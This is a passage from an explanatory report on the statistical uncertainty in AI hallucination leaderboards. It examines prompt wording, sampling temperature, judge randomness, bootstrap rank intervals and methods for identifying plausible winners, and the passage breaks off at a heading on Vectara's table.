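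On Med-HALT, the two models have nearly the same accuracy, and rewording the prompt hardly changes it, yet the first model changes its answer on about twice as many questions as the second. Most errors on TruthfulQA persist across rewordings. For instance, Llama 3 8B Instruct consistently names Rosa Parks as the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up a bus seat to a white passenger, though Claudette Colvin did so nine months earlier. Med-HALT has many more errors that appear under some wordings but not others, often with the model switching from one number to another.

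Adding prompts can raise ambiguity but never lower it, because a question counts as ambiguous if even one prompt gives a different result. TruthfulQA had the most prompts of the three and the lowest ambiguity, so the number of prompts does not explain the contrast. The type of change might explain it, since reordering the answer options may affect a model's answers more than reordering the sample questions.

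Accuracy varied much more on FEVER, a set of claims to verify. The researchers drew 50 different sets of sample questions for it. Llama 3 8B averaged 57.2% with a standard deviation of 11.9 points, while the instruction-tuned version averaged 81.5% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. On a single prompt, Llama 3 8B could therefore score well above or well below other models with similar averages.

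The study also found limits to two common remedies. Detectors that rely on a model's uncertainty were better at telling stable answers from unstable ones than right answers from wrong ones, so they can miss persistent errors. Retrieval, in which the model first receives relevant documents, reduced errors overall but made some persistent errors depend on the prompt's wording, because rewording a question often changed which documents were retrieved.

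### How much of the instability comes from scoring

Ganesh and colleagues scored models by the probabilities of the answer options, so their figures probably overstate the instability that a leaderboard with free-form answers would show. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared scoring methods by giving seven models 12 prompts on each of six benchmarks. On a school science test, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts when they scored it by probability. When a language model judged its written answers, the standard deviation across prompts was only half a point.

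SimpleQA, one of the six benchmarks, is closer to AA-Omniscience because models write short factual answers from memory. For 50 of its questions, human graders checked GPT-4.1 mini's answers under all 12 prompts, and for 88% of the questions all 12 answers received the same grade. The rankings of the seven models under different prompts had an average correlation of 0.81, which Hua and colleagues describe as high. But the correlation would still be 0.89 if three separate pairs of neighbours in a list of seven swapped places. The reported average is lower than that, so it is weak evidence that close ranks are stable.

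### When a new wording changes the order

Like judge errors, prompt effects can change the ranking only if they differ between models. Statisticians call this an interaction between model and prompt.

In *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), rewording the prompt reversed the order of two models. The paper's reliability score is the share of 1,080 items on which a model answers correctly or, where no answer exists, abstains. With the standard prompt, Qwen2.5-3B scored 38.2% and Llama 3 8B 35.5%. With a more compact prompt, Llama rose to 44.4% while Qwen barely changed, at 38.4%. Qwen's initial lead is within the range of chance by the unpaired formula, but the gap between the models moved by 8.7 points, almost three standard errors.

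Newer models also differ in how sensitive they are to rewording. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reworded the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. On average, the least favourable type of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 0.4 points and that of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by 5.7 points. Across all the changes tested, which included typos and stray quotation marks, a single change altered the order of six open models in 63% of cases. A swap between two neighbouring models was enough to count, so the rankings were less unstable than this figure suggests. Paraphrases were also the mildest type of change for most models.

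Some studies find that rewording the prompt has almost no effect. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) tried three prompts on DeepSeek-R1 with 1,004 items about academic authorship, and the mean hallucination rates changed little. But it tested only one model, so it could not show whether the effect of rewording differs between models.

### Why more items do not help

Suppose a publisher tests two models on n items and gives each item under all k prompts. Any effect that the models share cancels in the gap between them. Three sources of variance remain:

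Var(gap) = 2σ²_MP / k + 2σ²_MI / n + 2σ²_R / (n × k)

Here σ_MP is the model-by-prompt interaction, meaning how far a typical prompt moves one model's rate relative to its average effect on all models. σ_MI reflects items that are unusually hard or easy for one model, and σ_R covers everything specific to a single output, including sampling randomness and answers that flip with the wording. The factor of 2 arises because each model contributes its own variation.

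The first term does not contain n. With one prompt it stays at 2σ²_MP even if the publisher adds a million items. Suppose σ_MP is half a point, and the other two terms each contribute a standard error of 0.6 points with 1,000 items and one prompt. The standard error of the gap would then be:

| Items | Prompts | Outputs per model | Standard error of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.10 points |
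| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 10, all used on each item | 10,000 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 10, one used on each item | 1,000 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 10, one used on each item | 10,000 | 0.35 |

With a single prompt, the standard error cannot fall below 0.71 points. The fourth row requires no more evaluations than the first, because the publisher divides the existing items among ten prompts. Both models receive the same prompt for each item.

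### PromptEval: a hundred prompts for the price of two

Dividing the items among the prompts gives a good average over prompts but only a rough estimate for each one. Running every item under every prompt would give each prompt's score on the full set of items, but with a hundred prompts it would take a hundred times as many runs. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, a method that needs fewer runs. It uses ideas from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who answered different questions.

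PromptEval first runs a small selection of prompt–item pairs, balanced so that each prompt and each item appears about equally often. It then fits a model in which the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / ( 1 + e^−(θ − β) )

where θ describes how well the prompt works for the language model and β how hard the item is. The fitted values predict the results of the pairs that were too expensive to run. Averaging the real and predicted results for each prompt gives 100 estimated scores, from which a publisher can read the median or the score under an unlucky prompt. More elaborate versions also use the text of the prompts, so that results for one wording inform the estimate for a similar one.

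On MMLU, this method recovered the spread of scores across 100 prompts using about as many outputs as two ordinary runs produce. Estimating the extremes takes more data than estimating the median. The basic formula assumes that a prompt makes all items easier or harder together, so it can estimate a rate but cannot identify which answers would change.

Polo and colleagues also ran all 100 prompts on 15 open models. Averaged over MMLU's 57 subjects, scores varied little between prompts, and Llama 3 70B Instruct always came first. Within a single subject, scores on the best and worst prompts typically differed by about 10 points, and the best prompts differed from model to model, as one would expect if the interaction between model and prompt is large. In a separate test of four similar models, rewording the judge's instructions changed the ranking for 36% of the judge prompts.

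Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, reanalysed the MMLU data and found that the choice of subjects affected the ranking more than the choice of prompts. However, their scores average over 100 prompts, which cuts the standard error from the interaction between model and prompt to a tenth of what it would be with the single prompt that most leaderboards use.

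### Instructions to abstain

Telling a model that it may abstain changes the task as well as the wording. Every publisher has to decide whether to do this, and the choice can affect hallucination rates more than any paraphrase, because those rates depend heavily on how often models abstain. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave acceptable descriptions 38.8% of the time. But Llama's hallucination rate was 30.0% and Gemma's was 58.7%, because Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma declined under 3%.

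Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added the option "Unknown" to true/false questions. On one set of 500, the models had to decide whether a conclusion followed from the statements supplied, which makes it a grounded task. Subtracting correct answers and abstentions from 100% gives the share of wrong answers:

| Model | Wrong, true/false only | Wrong, with "Unknown" | Abstained |
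|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 38.1% | 7.4% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 23.5% | 7.3% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21.6% | 4.6% | 42.4% |

Adding one word to the prompt, the answer option "Unknown", reduced the gap between GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini from almost 15 points to 0.1. Not all the abstentions were well judged. When Ling and colleagues removed the option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had abstained on, where guessing would give 50%. Offering an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect as offering "Unknown".

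Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that 12 versions of small open models also responded more to the prompt's form than to its content. The prompt told them to abstain if their probability of being correct was below 75%. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have produced many more abstentions, but average abstention fell by 0.8 points. Without the line, under the same rule, versions of OLMo 3 abstained on 48% to 70% of questions and versions of Tulu 3 on 5% or 6%.

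Asking for short answers can also make models less reliable. Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, found this effect in most of the models it tested, with resistance to hallucination falling by up to 20%, according to DIGIT. AA-Omniscience and Vectara's leaderboard both limit output length, so both partly measure how models respond to requests for brevity.

### Is one prompt for everyone fair?

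A publisher can defend using a single prompt because every model gets the same one. Fixing the wording in advance stops developers from choosing the prompt that gives their model the best score, and it makes the test easy to repeat. Meng and colleagues kept a standard prompt for comparability, but conceded that a single prompt doesn't separate what a model knows from how well it follows instructions.

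Giving every model the same prompt makes the comparison fair, but it does not show that the ranking holds for other prompts. A fair comparison is enough for a buyer whose product will use the leaderboard's exact wording. Anyone else is using the ranking to predict how models will behave under a different prompt, and equal treatment under one wording does not make that prediction accurate.

The same prompt can also suit some models better than others. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instructed GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen to abstain below a stated level of confidence. The same instruction barely worked on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at most thresholds. With 13 of 20 paraphrases, however, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at the highest threshold. A leaderboard that used the original wording would have given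 all four models the same prompt and made it look as if Gemma hardly ever abstains.

A test with ten prompts is as fair as a test with one, provided every model receives the same ten. Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose them. Asking a language model for paraphrases is easy, but Romanou and colleagues suspect that such paraphrases standardise the language and make questions easier. Ten paraphrases could therefore vary less than prompts written by ten real users.

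## Asking the same question again: randomness in answers and verdicts

A test with ten prompts still misses the randomness in answers and verdicts if it runs each prompt only once. A model can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, and a language-model judge can pass a summary that it failed earlier. Most leaderboards record one answer and one verdict per item, so this randomness affects their results, but readers cannot measure it from the tables.

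### What temperature does

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives each candidate token a score s, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = e^(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/T)

Suppose a model has to name a year and has two serious candidates, 1912 with a score of 2 and 1913 with a score of 1. At a sampling temperature of 1, it writes 1912 in 73% of runs. The share rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 62% at 2. At zero, the software takes the token with the highest score.

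A lower temperature makes answers more repeatable, but it can raise or lower the hallucination rate. The table assumes that each question has one right and one wrong answer and that the model never abstains:

| Chance of the right answer at temperature 1 | Hallucination rate at 1 | Hallucination rate at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on half the questions, 60% on the rest | 25% | 0% |
| 90% on half the questions, 40% on the rest | 35% | 50% |
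| 60% on half the questions, 40% on the rest | 50% | 50% |

At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, which helps on questions where that answer is right and hurts on the others. In the last row the two effects cancel. A study can therefore find the same average rate at two temperatures even if temperature changes individual answers.

The effect could also differ between models and change their ranking. On AA-Omniscience, models that answer directly and models that reason first have different default temperatures, so any comparison between the two kinds includes this effect.

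### Different answers at temperature zero

A model at temperature zero may give different answers to the same prompt, although in principle it should always give the same one. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists hardware among the sources of variation in AI tests. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digits. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

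A provider's servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. This changes the results only slightly, but when two tokens have almost the same score, it can decide which one ranks first. The model then bases the rest of its answer on that token, so two answers to the same question can end up quite different. Khoeurn and colleagues cite earlier work in which outputs varied enough to change model rankings, even at supposedly deterministic settings.

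Providers also change the model behind a name. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google DeepMind, left out Gemini 3.5 Flash because Google had retired it and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Anyone who repeated an older test under the old name would have measured the new model. Batching effects average out over many runs, but a replacement like this shifts the results of every later run.

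### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. For its first report on the project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), staff scored the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* reports that there were five models. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news item that appears to cover the same test, lists Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

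The models answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehoods around the more sensitive topics. Their more common faults were giving outdated information and presenting rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Models were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer.

Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and when the question is asked in different ways. This definition combines run-to-run variation, prompt sensitivity and real changes in what a chatbot knows. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) found 39 major errors in five months, and some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing fact checks published in the meantime. A simple count of changed answers would include these improvements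 as inconsistency.

The daily record can help distinguish chance from new information. If a chatbot has a constant 80% chance of answering a question correctly, it will be wrong one day and right the next about 16% of the time (0.2 × 0.8), or around 11 times in ten weeks. A chatbot that has found a new source would show a run of wrong answers followed by a run of right ones. Asking each question several times on the same day would distinguish the two explanations faster, since new information has little time to arrive between attempts.

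### More repetitions or more questions

Ten weeks of daily answers amount to 1,540 per chatbot, but they still cover only 22 questions. With n questions and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is

Var(mean) = σ²_B / n + σ²_W / (nK)

Here σ²_B is the variance between questions and σ²_W is the variance between runs of the same question. Miller separates these two parts, and repeating questions reduces only the second term.

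Suppose a chatbot is asked the 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scores 80%. If it gets the same questions right every day, the standard error of its score as an estimate of its accuracy on similar questions stays at 8.5 points. If it instead has an 80% chance of getting each question right each day, the standard error falls from 8.5 points after one day to 1.0 after ten weeks.

Most models are somewhere in between. Take a model that hallucinates in half its summaries of one article in ten, and never on the others. Its hallucination rate is 5%, σ²_B is 0.0225 and σ²_W is 0.025:

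| Articles | Runs per article | Outputs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.69 points |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.31 |

For the same number of outputs, new articles always do at least as well as repetitions, because they reduce both terms. Repetitions make sense when new questions are expensive. If a question costs c_Q to prepare and each run costs c_R, the best number of runs per question is

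K = √( (c_Q / c_R) × (σ²_W / σ²_B) )

With the variances above, K is about 10 if an expert-written question costs $50 and a run costs 50 cents. A budget of $10,000 then buys either 198 questions with one run each, which gives a standard error of 1.5 points, or 181 questions with ten runs each, which lowers it to 1.2. If a question costs no more than a run, K is about 1 and repeating runs wastes money.

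Repeated runs help more when comparing two models, because the difficulty the models share cancels out. Suppose both models have trouble with the same 100 of 1,000 articles. Model A fails on them half the time and model B 60% of the time, giving them hallucination rates of 5% and 6%. With one run per article, the one-point gap has a standard error of 0.71 points. Ten runs per article reduce it to 0.24 points, close to the 0.22 points from one run on each of 10,000 different articles. But if each model always gave the same result on the same article, as models usually did in the programming tests of Zhou and colleagues, the extra runs would not reduce the standard error.

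A publisher can find out which case applies by running each item just twice. For pass-or-fail results, σ²_W is half the share of items on which the two runs disagree. In the example with one model, the runs would disagree on 5% of articles.

### When every answer has to be right

An average can hide how often a model fails somewhere in a long job. If a model is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets 100 attempts right is

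0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366

or about 37%. At 99.5% per attempt, the chance is 61%. A half-point difference between two models has become a difference of 24 points, but the evidence for it is no stronger. On a test of 1,000 items, the models would have about ten failures and five, and an unpaired comparison would give a z of only 1.3.

The 37% figure depends on errors being independent. A model can also be right 99% of the time by always answering 99 out of 100 questions correctly and always missing the other one. A user who picks one of these questions at random and asks it 100 times then has a 99% chance of getting only right answers, but one who asks each question once will always get one wrong answer.

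*Humanity's First Exam* measures this kind of reliability on easy tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. At least three of four people had to solve each original without help. Kelly and colleagues ran every prompt six times on 18 models.

Their main score is the probability that 16 answers, four for each prompt in a family, are all correct. They calculate it from the six runs by considering every way of choosing four. If a model fails one run of a prompt, only 5 of the 15 possible choices avoid the failure, so the prompt's score drops from 100% to 33%. The family's score is the product of its four prompt scores. The last column of the table shows what the family score would be if all 16 attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed:

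| Model | Single attempt right | All 16 right | All 16, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% ± 4.3 | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% ± 5.2 | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% ± 6.4 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% ± 7.6 | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% ± 6.0 | 0.2% |

The actual scores are higher because failures concentrate on particular prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra has a 97.9% chance of solving a prompt at least once in four attempts and a 97.5% chance of solving it all four times. These figures are so close that asking the model again would rarely expose a mistake. Across all the models, about half the shortfall in the family score came from prompts a model never solved, and the rest came from prompts it solved only sometimes.

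For the 12 best models, failure on one version of a question only weakly predicted failure on the slightly changed versions in the same family. But different models tended to fail on the same version. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on a single version, which accounted for 78 failed runs, while the other three versions together accounted for 11.

Scoring by complete families makes the gaps between models look larger, but it also widens the error bars. Claude Opus 5.5 trails Astra by 6.6 points on single attempts and by 29.4 on complete families, a gap about 4.5 times as large with a margin of error about 2.9 times as large. Astra's lead of 5.5 points over GPT-6.2 Sol has an unpaired margin of 6.7 points, so even first place is uncertain. Although each model produced 3,264 answers, Astra's margin of 4.3 points is about what 136 independent pass-or-fail items would give.

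Refusals also affect the order. One refusal among the six runs counts against a family as much as one wrong answer, and Opus 5.5 lost 4.4 points because it refused 1.6% of the time. Counting every refusal, cut-off answer and technical error as correct would swap three pairs of neighbouring models.

Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had made at least one of their trial models fail, so the 92.4% isn't an estimate of reliability in everyday use. It isn't a hallucination rate either, because 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, and only 8% involved accepting a false premise or giving the familiar solution to a puzzle whose details had changed.

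### Judges that change their verdicts

When the judge is a language model, it adds its own randomness. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, 29 pairs of answers and asked each model 50 times which answer was better. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, which makes inconsistent verdicts more likely.

At a temperature of 1, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same pair. The median flip rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but both judges had flip rates above 20% on eight of the 29 pairs. The highest rate was 56%. Rates above 50% were possible because a judge could also declare a tie.

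The flip rate measures how often a single verdict differs from the majority. Yagubyan describes the average as one verdict in seven changing on a rerun, but two single verdicts disagree more often than that, because either can differ from the majority. With two possible verdicts and a flip rate of q, they disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). The 14 steadier pairs had an average flip rate of 2.9% and the other 15 had 23.6%, which implies that two runs would disagree on about 21% of pairs.

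At temperature zero, with ten runs per pair, the flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to batching and rounding. But the main experiment shuffled which answer came first, and if the temperature-zero runs did too, the order may have caused some of the flips. One pair still had a flip rate of 50%, the rate expected from a judge that always chose the first answer. Repeating the test with a fixed order would show whether the order contributed.

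Repeating the verdict and taking the majority makes the result more consistent, but with diminishing returns. A single verdict matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time. Taking the majority of three verdicts raised this to about 90%, and 11 verdicts raised it to 95%. For the 15 less stable pairs, reaching 90% took 15 verdicts. The 50-run majority is only the judge's most frequent verdict, so matching it doesn't show agreement with human judgments.

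The judges also scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, again 50 times. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variance in these scores, and differences between runs accounted for the other 44.7%. With one score for each of the 29 questions, the average would have a standard error of 0.17 points. Taking 50 scores for each question would lower this to 0.125 but require 1,421 more scores. Doubling the number of questions, with one score each, would lower it to 0.118 and require only 29 more.

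### From flipped verdicts to reversed ranks

Yagubyan concludes that a test with 100 questions contains 13.6 incorrect outcomes per run, and that this could reverse the order of models up to 10 points apart. But the number of flips is a poor measure of that risk, because the flips don't all favour the same model.

Suppose model A would win 55 of 100 comparisons and model B 45 if the judge always gave its majority verdict. With a flip rate of 13.6% on every question, A loses about 7.5 of its wins and gains about 6.1 of B's. Its expected total falls by only 1.4, to 53.6. The standard deviation of that total is

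√( 100 × 0.136 × 0.864 ) = 3.4

For B to finish ahead, A's total has to fall below 50, which happens in about 11% of runs. If all the flips went against A, it would have only 41 wins and would lose every time. The table gives the same calculation for other cases:

| Wins by majority verdict | Expected flips | Standard deviation of A's wins | Chance that B finishes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 to 48 | 13.6 | 3.4 | 28% |
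| 55 to 45 | 13.6 | 3.4 | 11% |
| 60 to 40 | 13.6 | 3.4 | 1% |
| 550 to 450 | 136 | 10.8 | below 0.1% |

Yagubyan is therefore right that random verdicts can reverse close ranks on a small test. Such reversals are less likely on a larger test, because a lead grows in proportion to the number of questions while the net effect of the flips grows only with its square root. On the test with 100 questions, taking the majority of 11 verdicts would lower the flip rate to about 5% and reduce B's chance of finishing ahead from 11% to 1%. This reduces only the uncertainty from the judge. The choice of questions is a separate source of uncertainty, with a standard deviation of 3.6 wins.

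Flips cancel out less on a hallucination leaderboard, where the judge checks each output separately and most outputs are free of hallucinations. If 2% of verdicts flip at random on a test of 1,000 outputs, a model with 50 hallucinations gains about 19 false alarms and loses one real detection, so its measured rate rises from 5.0% to 6.8%. The rate for a second model with 55 hallucinations rises by almost the same amount, so the expected gap stays close to five outputs. But the standard deviation of that gap is 6.3 outputs, so the judge's randomness alone would put the worse model ahead about one time in five.

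Vectara's detector avoids this problem because it calculates a score instead of writing a verdict. Apart from rounding, it gives the same summary the same score every time. Scoring the same summaries again would not make the leaderboard more precise, but asking the models for new summaries of the same articles would measure the randomness in their writing.

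## Computing the uncertainty of a rank: bootstrap intervals and sets of plausible winners

A model's rank is one plus the number of models with a lower hallucination rate, so it can change even if the model's own rate stays the same. The rank also depends on the chance errors in every competitor's rate, and near the top of a leaderboard many competitors may be within a standard error or two. The earlier calculations mostly compared two models at a time, but calling one model the best of 50 involves 49 comparisons at once, and the reader picked that model because of its result.

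### Why the leader's rate is usually too low

Suppose ten models with the same true hallucination rate, 3.3%, are each tested on 7,731 articles. Each measured rate has a standard error of 0.2 points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the ten measured rates will average 1.54 standard errors below the true rate and the highest 1.54 above it, so the first model will have a measured rate of about 3.0% and the last about 3.6%. Chance alone therefore produces a gap of about 0.6 points, three times the gap between GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on Vectara's leaderboard.

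On a fresh set of articles, the leader's expected rate would be 3.3% again, and its chance of coming first would be one in ten. Economists call this effect the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who overestimated the value most. Each model's measured rate is equally likely to be too high or too low, but selecting the model that came first introduces a bias.

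*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the size of this bias on 14 general benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which had results for 173 models on 500 programming tasks, two models shared first place with 79.2%. About 0.9 points of that score were probably luck. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, which is less than the estimated luck in the leading score.

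To check their correction, Xu and colleagues repeatedly split each benchmark in half, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. The leader's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after it. These errors are larger than on the full benchmarks because scores on half a test vary more by chance.

Keeping the test items private prevents developers from tuning their models to them, but it doesn't remove this bias. Adding items does, though slowly. Xu and colleagues give a rule for the number of items, and for the ten equal models it works out as

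n = ( 1.54 × √(0.033 × 0.967) / 0.001 )² ≈ 76,000

articles to reduce the leader's expected luck to 0.1 points.

### Ranking the models on resampled tests

The bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty of a rank as well as a rate. It needs a table with one row per test item and one column per model, in which each cell records whether the model's output failed. The steps are:

1. Draw as many rows as the test has items, at random and with replacement, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all.
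2. Calculate every model's rate from these rows and rank the models.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, recording each model's rank every time.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of each model's ranks. The range that remains is its 95% rank interval.

Because the first step draws whole rows, a hard article counts against all the models that failed on it or against none of them. The bootstrap therefore has the same advantage as a paired comparison. The two models from the first section failed on 50 and 70 of 1,000 items, with 30 failures in common. The better one would finish first in about 99.5% of resamples, compared with 97% if their failures had been unrelated.

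This procedure works badly when models are nearly tied, because it treats the gaps in the original test as real. Among the ten equal models, the leader scored 0.3 points better than its true rate by luck. It carries that advantage into every resample, so it will keep finishing near the top, and the last model will keep finishing near the bottom. In simulations, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) found that bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% of the time when some were. Its standard is strict, since the interval has to include every position that the tied models share.

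Xu and colleagues deal with ties by drawing fewer rows, 268 instead of 500 for SWE-bench Verified. The smaller resamples are noisier, so only large gaps still determine the order. The two leaders came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, and their 80% rank intervals ran from 1 to 6. Thirteen models whose intervals shared at least one position formed the leading group.

Xu and colleagues use the same resamples to correct for luck. They calculate how far the winner's score in each resample exceeds its own score on the full test, average this excess, and multiply the average by √(268/500) because smaller resamples exaggerate it. They acknowledge that there is no general rule for how many rows to draw.

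### SHROOM-Visions: a winner that could be tenth

The SHROOM-Visions 2026 competition published rank intervals of this kind (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*). Its 27 teams built detectors that mark the hallucinated characters in a model's answer to a question about an image and classify the type of error. The competition therefore ranked detectors, whereas Vectara ranks the models that hallucinate. The test set had about 1,200 items in each of four languages.

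The organisers resampled the test items 25,000 times. On the score that also requires identifying the correct type of error, the English winner had a mean rank of 2.9 and a 95% interval from 1 to 10. The Chinese winner had a mean rank of 2.0 and an interval from 1 to 7. Among the top five entries, intervals spanned up to 10 positions in Chinese, 14 in French and Italian, and 15 in English.

Vázquez and colleagues suggest that chance matters most where all the systems score poorly, as they did in English. Four languages are not enough to establish this. Low scores alone would not widen the intervals if the gaps between entries were large compared with their standard errors.

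A publisher could apply the same procedure to a leaderboard of language models, but the intervals would have different widths because SHROOM-Visions gives each answer a graded score, while Vectara counts rare failures on a much larger set of articles. The competition used the ordinary bootstrap, so near-ties may have made even these wide intervals too narrow.

Some of the test items were answers by real models, and others were texts into which people had deliberately inserted errors. The rankings for Chinese had the narrowest intervals, yet the ranking on randomly chosen model answers had a correlation of only 0.575 with the ranking on the human-written texts. Resampling keeps the mix of items roughly constant, so a narrow interval, here or on a model leaderboard, doesn't mean that the rank would hold with a different mix.

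### Which models could be the best?

A buyer who wants the best model may not need a rank interval for all the others. *The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) examines how often the top-ranked model is truly the best, using simulations based on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a general ranking of open models. When the test prompts were redrawn, the winner was the true best between 0% and 58% of the time. The prompts here are test items, so this result reflects the effect of choosing different questions, not of rewording them.

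These percentages count a wrong winner that is 0.01 points worse than the best model the same as one that is 5 points worse, so a buyer who trusted the ranking might have lost very little.

The paper recommends a method called Multiple Comparisons with the Best, which produces a set of plausible winners. A model stays in the set unless some rival is significantly better. But each extra rival adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose 20 models are equally good and a publisher tests one of them against each of the other 19. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the model would be wrongly excluded 62% of the time.

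The simplest solution is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. With 19 rivals, a model drops out only if it trails by 2.79 standard errors, instead of 1.64. This is safe but stricter than necessary, because the comparisons use the same items and their errors are correlated.

A paired bootstrap can find a less strict threshold that takes this relationship into account. In each resample, the publisher measures how many standard errors each gap between two models moves from its original value, and records the largest movement. The threshold is the value that this largest movement exceeds in only 5% of resamples. If a model drops out only when it trails some rival by more than that many standard errors, the true best model stays in the set about 95% of the time.

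With this method, *The Leaderboard Lottery* found sets of 8 to 35 plausible winners. A larger test might exclude many of the models in a set of 35, so being in the same set does not mean that they are equally good.

### Rank intervals from pairwise comparisons

Pairwise comparisons can also produce a rank interval for every model. If B models are significantly better than a given model, W are significantly worse, and the leaderboard has M models, the interval runs from

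1 + B to M − W

For example, if 3 models on a leaderboard of 20 are significantly better than a given model and 10 are significantly worse, that model's rank is between 4 and 10. Each model that the test cannot distinguish from it widens the interval. These tests again need a correction for multiple comparisons.

Neuhof and Benjamini use this rule in a two-level framework. The first level gives each model an interval for its true rank on each task, such as one subject in the MMLU knowledge test. They used results that PromptEval's developers had collected for 15 models, averaged over 100 prompts. In high school macroeconomics the models formed several distinct groups, but in abstract algebra none could be told apart.

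The second level predicts where a model would rank on a new task. It sorts the upper ends of the model's intervals on all the tasks and cuts off the most extreme, then does the same with the lower ends. With 47 subjects, Neuhof and Benjamini used the 12th most favourable upper end and the 12th least favourable lower end. These prediction intervals are guaranteed only 45% coverage, because they allowed a 5% error at the first level and 50% at the second.

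Higher guarantees require many tasks, at least 39 if the error at each level is 5%. Vectara divides its articles into ten fields. With 95% intervals for each field, the guarantee could not exceed 77%, even if the prediction interval ran from the model's best possible rank in any field to its worst. The guarantee also assumes that the new task is drawn at random from the same population of tasks, which may not be true of a hospital's discharge letters.

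A prediction interval can be wide because the ranks on each task are imprecise or because the model really does better on some tasks than on others. Adding items reduces only the imprecision. On TabArena, which compares methods for predicting from tabular data, two leading methods had identical prediction intervals, but one had wide rank intervals on most of the 51 datasets, while the other had narrow intervals on some and wide ones on others. A buyer who knows which kind of data they have can make a better choice by using the intervals for individual tasks.

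Most rank intervals are valid only if the publisher fixes the number of items in advance and calculates the intervals once. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally good models and checked the results 200 times as they came in. Intervals with a nominal error of 5% gave at least one false result in 30% to 51% of runs. Stopping a test when the ranking looks clear makes this worse, because a false result can also look clear.

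Khosravi and Huo propose intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them. For each pair of models, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on every item that the first model will outscore the second. If the first model is no better, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so reaching that amount is evidence that the first model is better. A further correction accounts for testing all the pairs. The method requires a fixed list of models, but public leaderboards keep adding new ones.

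### Rank intervals for Vectara's table

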